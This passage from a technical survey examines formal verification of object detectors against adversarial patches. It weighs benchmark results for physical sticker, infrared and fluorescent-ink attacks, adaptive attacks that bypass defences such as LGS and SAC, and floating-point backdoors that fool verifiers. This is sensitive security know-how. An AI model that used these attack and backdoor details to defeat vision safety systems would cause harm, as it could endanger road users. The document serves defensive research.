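The output condition would also have to change, because the top-scoring box can match only one object. A guarantee against hiding attacks would need Liu and colleagues' condition for non-maximum suppression (NMS), which requires each object to keep a good box that no badly placed box can delete. A guarantee against phantom objects would need a separate condition that no other box passes the threshold.

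To check the NMS condition, the verifier has to bound the IoU between two predicted boxes. Brückner and colleagues' 169-point calculation doesn't apply, because it assumes one box is fixed. The 240 candidates form 28,680 pairs, although many are too far apart to overlap.

Liu and colleagues' optimiser averaged 4.9 seconds per object for full-size YOLO models. At that speed, checking each of the 225 windows once would add only 18 minutes per object. But branch and bound may have to repeat the check in every branch, and a window with 1,000 branches would then need 82 minutes for NMS alone. Each check should be faster on the small detector, which has about a hundredth as many candidates. Even so, the verifier would still need a quick way to rule out most pairs before it calls the optimiser.

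## What bounds add to attack experiments, and where they stop

Attacks take far less computation than proofs, so researchers can test them on full-size detectors, using printed stickers and thousands of photographs. Every successful attack lowers the upper bound on worst-case recall. How close that bound is to the true value depends on how well the attacker searched.

### Patches on photographed traffic signs

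In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a benchmark from 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. For each sign, they estimated how the camera angle and light would change a sticker's appearance, so that a program could realistically add any patch to the photograph. They specified patch sizes in inches, based on a standard size for each type of sign. The attacker knew the detector's weights but had to design a single patch for all signs of a type, using five other photographs.

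The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. The last three columns show versions with adversarial training.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adversarial | YOLOF, adversarial | DINO, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
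| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

On the ordinary detectors, the smallest patch raised the error rate by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the two large pieces together raised it by 46 to 54. Adversarial training removed most of the effect for Faster R-CNN and DINO, but with the largest patch YOLOF still failed on more than half the signs. DINO did better with patches than without, which Hingun and colleagues attribute to overfitting to some patches.

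Many earlier tests pasted patches onto artificial signs and did not account for lighting. In a version of the benchmark with 11 broad sign classes, the smallest patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of artificial signs but only 39.2% of real ones. Lighting affected the results more than camera angle did. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

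Hingun and colleagues conclude that visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs and a defended one on only 1%, but these figures match only the results for DINO. In the same 11-class test, the smallest patch succeeded on about 39% of signs for each of the other two undefended detectors, and on 5% and 13% for their adversarially trained versions. When the attacker designed a separate patch for each sign, the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. Hingun and colleagues call the rate for separate patches an upper bound for all attacks, but a better search could still find more failures.

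### Person detectors and a printed stop sign

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 11 detectors. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches, and their dataset contains 94,000 patched images. Against patches meant to hide people, the undefended detectors' average precision (AP) for people ranged from 4.56% for DDETR, a transformer-based detector, to 65.14% for YOLOv7, with a mean of 30.74%.

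Patches that resemble ordinary pictures did less damage. Without a defence, AP was 73.48% and 71.23% under two such attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three attacks that produce less natural patterns. However, the defences were also less effective against the natural-looking patches, and one of them, SAC, left the AP of 73.48% almost unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from up to nine metres away. As the distance increased, the attacks weakened and AP rose from 60% to 85%. Most of the defences that worked on digital images also worked on the photographs. An exception was PAD, which removed the patches but sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them too.

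A smaller test with printed patches produced weaker attacks. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, attached three natural-looking adversarial patches to a stop sign in front of a small robot car that ran YOLOv5n. At 30 centimetres, the largest patches filled about 14% of the image and lowered the detector's mean confidence from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. A plain white square of the same size lowered it to 0.51. At 60 centimetres, a black square had a larger effect than any of the adversarial patches, and at 90 centimetres the adversarial patches had almost no effect.

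D'Urso and colleagues report confidence scores rather than missed detections, so the number of failures depends on the score threshold. They also designed the patches on a larger model, YOLOv5m. A patch designed on the small model itself might have worked better, so the modest drops in confidence are weak evidence of how much the worst patch could affect that detector.

The highest success rates come from attacks that use invisible light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, February 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% on real traffic signs lit with near-infrared light. The tests covered different distances and angles, as well as a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack using ink that glows under ultraviolet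 light, which succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light and 96.72% of the time against five defences. These rates apply to favourable conditions, so they aren't directly comparable with the benchmark averages above.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

A low success rate may mean that the detector is robust, or that the attack was poor. Before building their certified classifier, Chiang and colleagues showed how much a poor attack can overstate robustness. They examined two defences for ImageNet classifiers that try to find and suppress a patch. Digital watermarking masks dense clusters of pixels that strongly affect the classifier's loss. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) tones down areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

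Both defences worked against an attack that did not account for them. Chiang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, which accounts for the defence in the patch's design. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Patch side in pixels | LGS, ordinary attack | LGS, adaptive attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78 | 14 | 56 | 13 |
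| 52 | 75 | 5 | 49 | 8 |
| 60 | 71 | 3 | 45 | 5 |

The 78% was a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but it was at least 64 points too high. Even the 14% may be too high, because the attacker was limited to placing the patch in the corners of the image.

In the detector benchmark, LGS raised the average AP for people from 30.74% to 71.58%, but Zheng and colleagues report that an attacker can bypass it easily by making the patch smoother. SAC, a detector defence from 2022 that uses a second network to locate the patch, raised average AP to 60.88% under ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attack also bypassed it easily.

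SAC can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. AP was 4.17% against AdvCloak, a patch design unfamiliar to SAC. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider range of patches that didn't include AdvCloak, and AP rose to 71.29%. This result doesn't rule out another design that would lower AP again.

PAD held up much better against adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard to optimise a patch by following gradients. They give a similar reason for why DIFFender, a defence that includes random steps, resists attack. These explanations address why a harmful patch is hard to find, but they don't show that none exists. Watermarking was hard to attack for a comparable reason, a step with no usable gradient, until Chiang and colleagues replaced that step with a simple approximation in the attack's calculations.

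### What a successful proof settles

A proof covers designs such as AdvCloak in advance, as long as they fall within the patch set. Chiang and colleagues note that the defender then need not worry about a stronger optimiser or a better position.

A proof also shows which objects are safe. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN kept 84% of its detected signs when the attacker designed a patch for each one, but nobody knows which of those signs a better patch would hide. If a verifier proved some of them safe, engineers could use stronger attacks or more computation on the rest.

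Rankings based on known attacks don't reflect this information. Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against one patch from an attack called T-SEA and measured an AP of 69.16% with ObjectSeeker and 68.50% with DetectorGuard, the two certified defences discussed earlier. NutNet, an uncertified defence, reached 87.42%. NutNet is the better choice for someone who expects only this attack, but it gives no lower limit on performance under other attacks.

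Zheng and colleagues write that certified defences prevent adaptive attacks within their threat models, but this holds only for objects that have certificates. When the patch could be anywhere, most objects in ObjectSeeker's tests had no certificate, so an adaptive attack could still succeed on them.

### From a sticker to a pixel rectangle

A proof covers a real sticker only if every pixel that the sticker changes lies inside the free region. Take the 16 × 16 pixel patch from the worked example. If the printed square doesn't line up with the camera's pixels, it touches 17 rows and 17 columns. If it is also tilted by 15 degrees, its width and height grow to

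16 (cos 15° + sin 15°) ≈ 19.6 pixels,

and it can touch 21 rows and columns. A 5-pixel blur then spreads its colours two pixels further on each side, which makes 25. A sticker seen from the side looks narrower and lopsided, but a large enough square still contains it.

The verifier must therefore allow for a 25 × 25 patch. With a new window every 8 pixels, each window grows from 23 to 32 pixels wide, and the number of free colour values in it almost doubles, from 1,587 to 3,072. The number of windows falls from 225 to 169, but each proof becomes harder.

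Patches made of several pieces are harder to verify against. On a 36-inch octagonal stop sign, the two 10 × 20 inch pieces in the traffic-sign benchmark would cover 37% of the surface. If they sit one above the other with a 10-inch gap, the smallest rectangle around both covers 56%. A verifier that treats them as one rectangular patch would have to prove that the detector recognises the sign from the remaining 44%, although the attacker leaves 63% visible.

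Alternatively, the verifier could free two small windows at once. The 225 windows in the worked example form 25,425 pairs, including the cases where both pieces lie in the same window. At 191 seconds per query, one image would take 56 days instead of 12 hours.

Shadows and camera settings can change pixels far from the sticker. A raised sticker casts a shadow beyond its edges, and a bright one may cause the camera to reduce the exposure of the whole picture. A larger rectangle can include the shadow but not the change in exposure. To cover both the patch and the exposure, the verifier could use the set

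{ r ⊙ (c·x + b) + (1 − r) ⊙ z },

where r is the patch mask and z the patch content, as before, while b shifts the brightness of the original image x and c changes its contrast. This adds only two free numbers, and brightness and contrast are the kinds of change that Brückner and colleagues already verified separately. The proof would still have to hold for every patch at every permitted exposure.

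### Ink, infrared light and the size of the free region

The proof holds however an attacker changes the pixels inside the rectangle, because it allows them to take any colour. A proof written with printed stickers in mind would therefore also cover fluorescent ink, as long as the ink stays inside the rectangle and its light doesn't affect the surroundings.

Infrared light is different because it can reach the whole sign. Zimmer and colleagues model it as a colour shift, strongest in red, over all of the sign except some small shaded squares, so a rectangle containing every changed pixel must contain the entire sign. If every pixel in that rectangle can take any value, the attacker can replace the sign with a picture of empty background, and no detector could pass verification.

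A useful proof would need a narrower set, in which each pixel on the sign can change only as much as the lamp could change it. If the lamp could raise the red value by 0.2, for example, the set would still have to allow a change of 51 brightness steps, compared with 8 in a typical norm-ball test. An infrared filter on the camera would prevent this attack. Zimmer and colleagues report that carmakers often omit these filters because they cost money and reduce performance in low light.

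### Patches that no one could print

The set of free pixels can also be too large, because it includes colours that a printed sticker could never show under the light in the scene. Hingun and colleagues model the light by replacing each printed value p with αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. In a shaded scene with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a sticker can produce only values from 0.1 to 0.6. A verifier could use this range instead of 0 to 1, which would halve the width of every input interval inside the patch. The proof would then hold only for light that keeps the sticker within that range.

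Most certificates also let the attacker choose a new patch for every image. A real sticker has to work in many frames as a car approaches, and usually on more than one sign. In the traffic-sign benchmark, patches made separately for each image succeeded about three times as often as patches shared across images against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. A low certified recall may therefore understate a detector's resistance to real stickers.

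If the free region contains every real sticker, a proof about it gives a valid lower limit on recall under printed patches. A digital attack or a verifier's counterexample does not give a valid upper limit, because the patch may fail when printed. Establishing that upper limit still requires printed tests, even where a verifier has completely settled the digital question.

### The next photograph

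A certificate covers only the photograph tested. It no longer applies once the car moves a metre closer, because the sign gets larger and the background shifts. In D'Urso and colleagues' test, large patches that cut confidence by more than 0.3 at 30 centimetres had almost no effect at 90. A proof for the image at 90 centimetres would not show that the detector resists the same patch at 30.

To estimate how often new scenes would pass, engineers still need a random sample of the conditions in which the detector will work. A thousand neighbouring frames from one street are a poor substitute because they all show nearly the same scene.

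### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Rounding can make the network in the car behave differently from the exact-arithmetic version that the verifier analysed, even for the tested photograph. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

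Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted backdoors that depend on the machine running the network. One backdoor relies on the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. 64-bit arithmetic gives the exact answer, 1, but 32-bit arithmetic loses the added 1 and gives 0. Depending on the result, a digit classifier either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or drops to 0.11%.

Other backdoors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. On the same graphics processor and software, one network worked normally when it processed ten images at a time but failed when it processed one. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and each missed at least two of the four types of backdoor. A verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still miss what the deployed network does.

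These networks were sabotaged, and the danger for ordinary ones appears much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier whose code is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. The certifier computes a limit L on how fast a classifier's margin can change and certifies an image if the margin exceeds L·ε, where ε is the permitted L2 change.

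On three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also searched the test images at the usual values, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. Murray then changed the weights so that very large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in practice. The altered MNIST classifier was still 98.33% accurate, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

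### Remedies for rounding errors and bugs

Murray's remedy is to calculate a limit E on the total effect of rounding and certify an image only if

margin > L·ε + E.

The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates the search found. It works for fully connected classifiers with ReLUs. The theory excludes the logistic function, which many YOLO models use to place their boxes, because computers round its result. The program Murray tested is also an unverified implementation of the verified theory, so it could contain bugs.

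Szász and colleagues suggest keeping the deployment constant instead. If the network always performs its operations in the same order and with the same precision, bound propagation can follow that order and account for the rounding. The guarantee then applies only to that setup, and a new graphics processor or batch size could require a new proof.

Masking defences avoid part of the problem because their proofs use the network's actual outputs on masked images rather than bounds that assume exact arithmetic. The proofs still require the deployed network to return the same output for the same masked image. If a hardware change moves a score across a threshold, a certificate based on the old output may no longer hold.

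The verification competition shows how often such details matter. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The table counts the incorrect results in the regular track, including reported failures without a valid counterexample.

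| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

For each tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose, so every additional error was a claimed proof that a borderline counterexample contradicted. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, had by far the most of these errors.

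To catch ordinary bugs, the competition includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, with 50 problems that have a counterexample and 50 that don't. Its designer knows every answer in advance, so any wrong proof there will be noticed, though a tool could pass all 100 and still fail elsewhere. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier and so easier to trust. But if the proof describes exact arithmetic, checking it won't reveal a failure caused by rounding in the deployed network.

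### Standards and aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. In aviation, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace wrote a 2023 report with the European regulator EASA on formal methods for machine-learning assurance. In a benchmark description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the company states that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to gain approval from certification authorities. It calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. The benchmark covers networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data, and its robustness tests change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Anyone presenting similar evidence for a camera-based runway detector would also have to justify the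 assumed patch size and the choice of test scenes, and show that the verified network matches the one on board.
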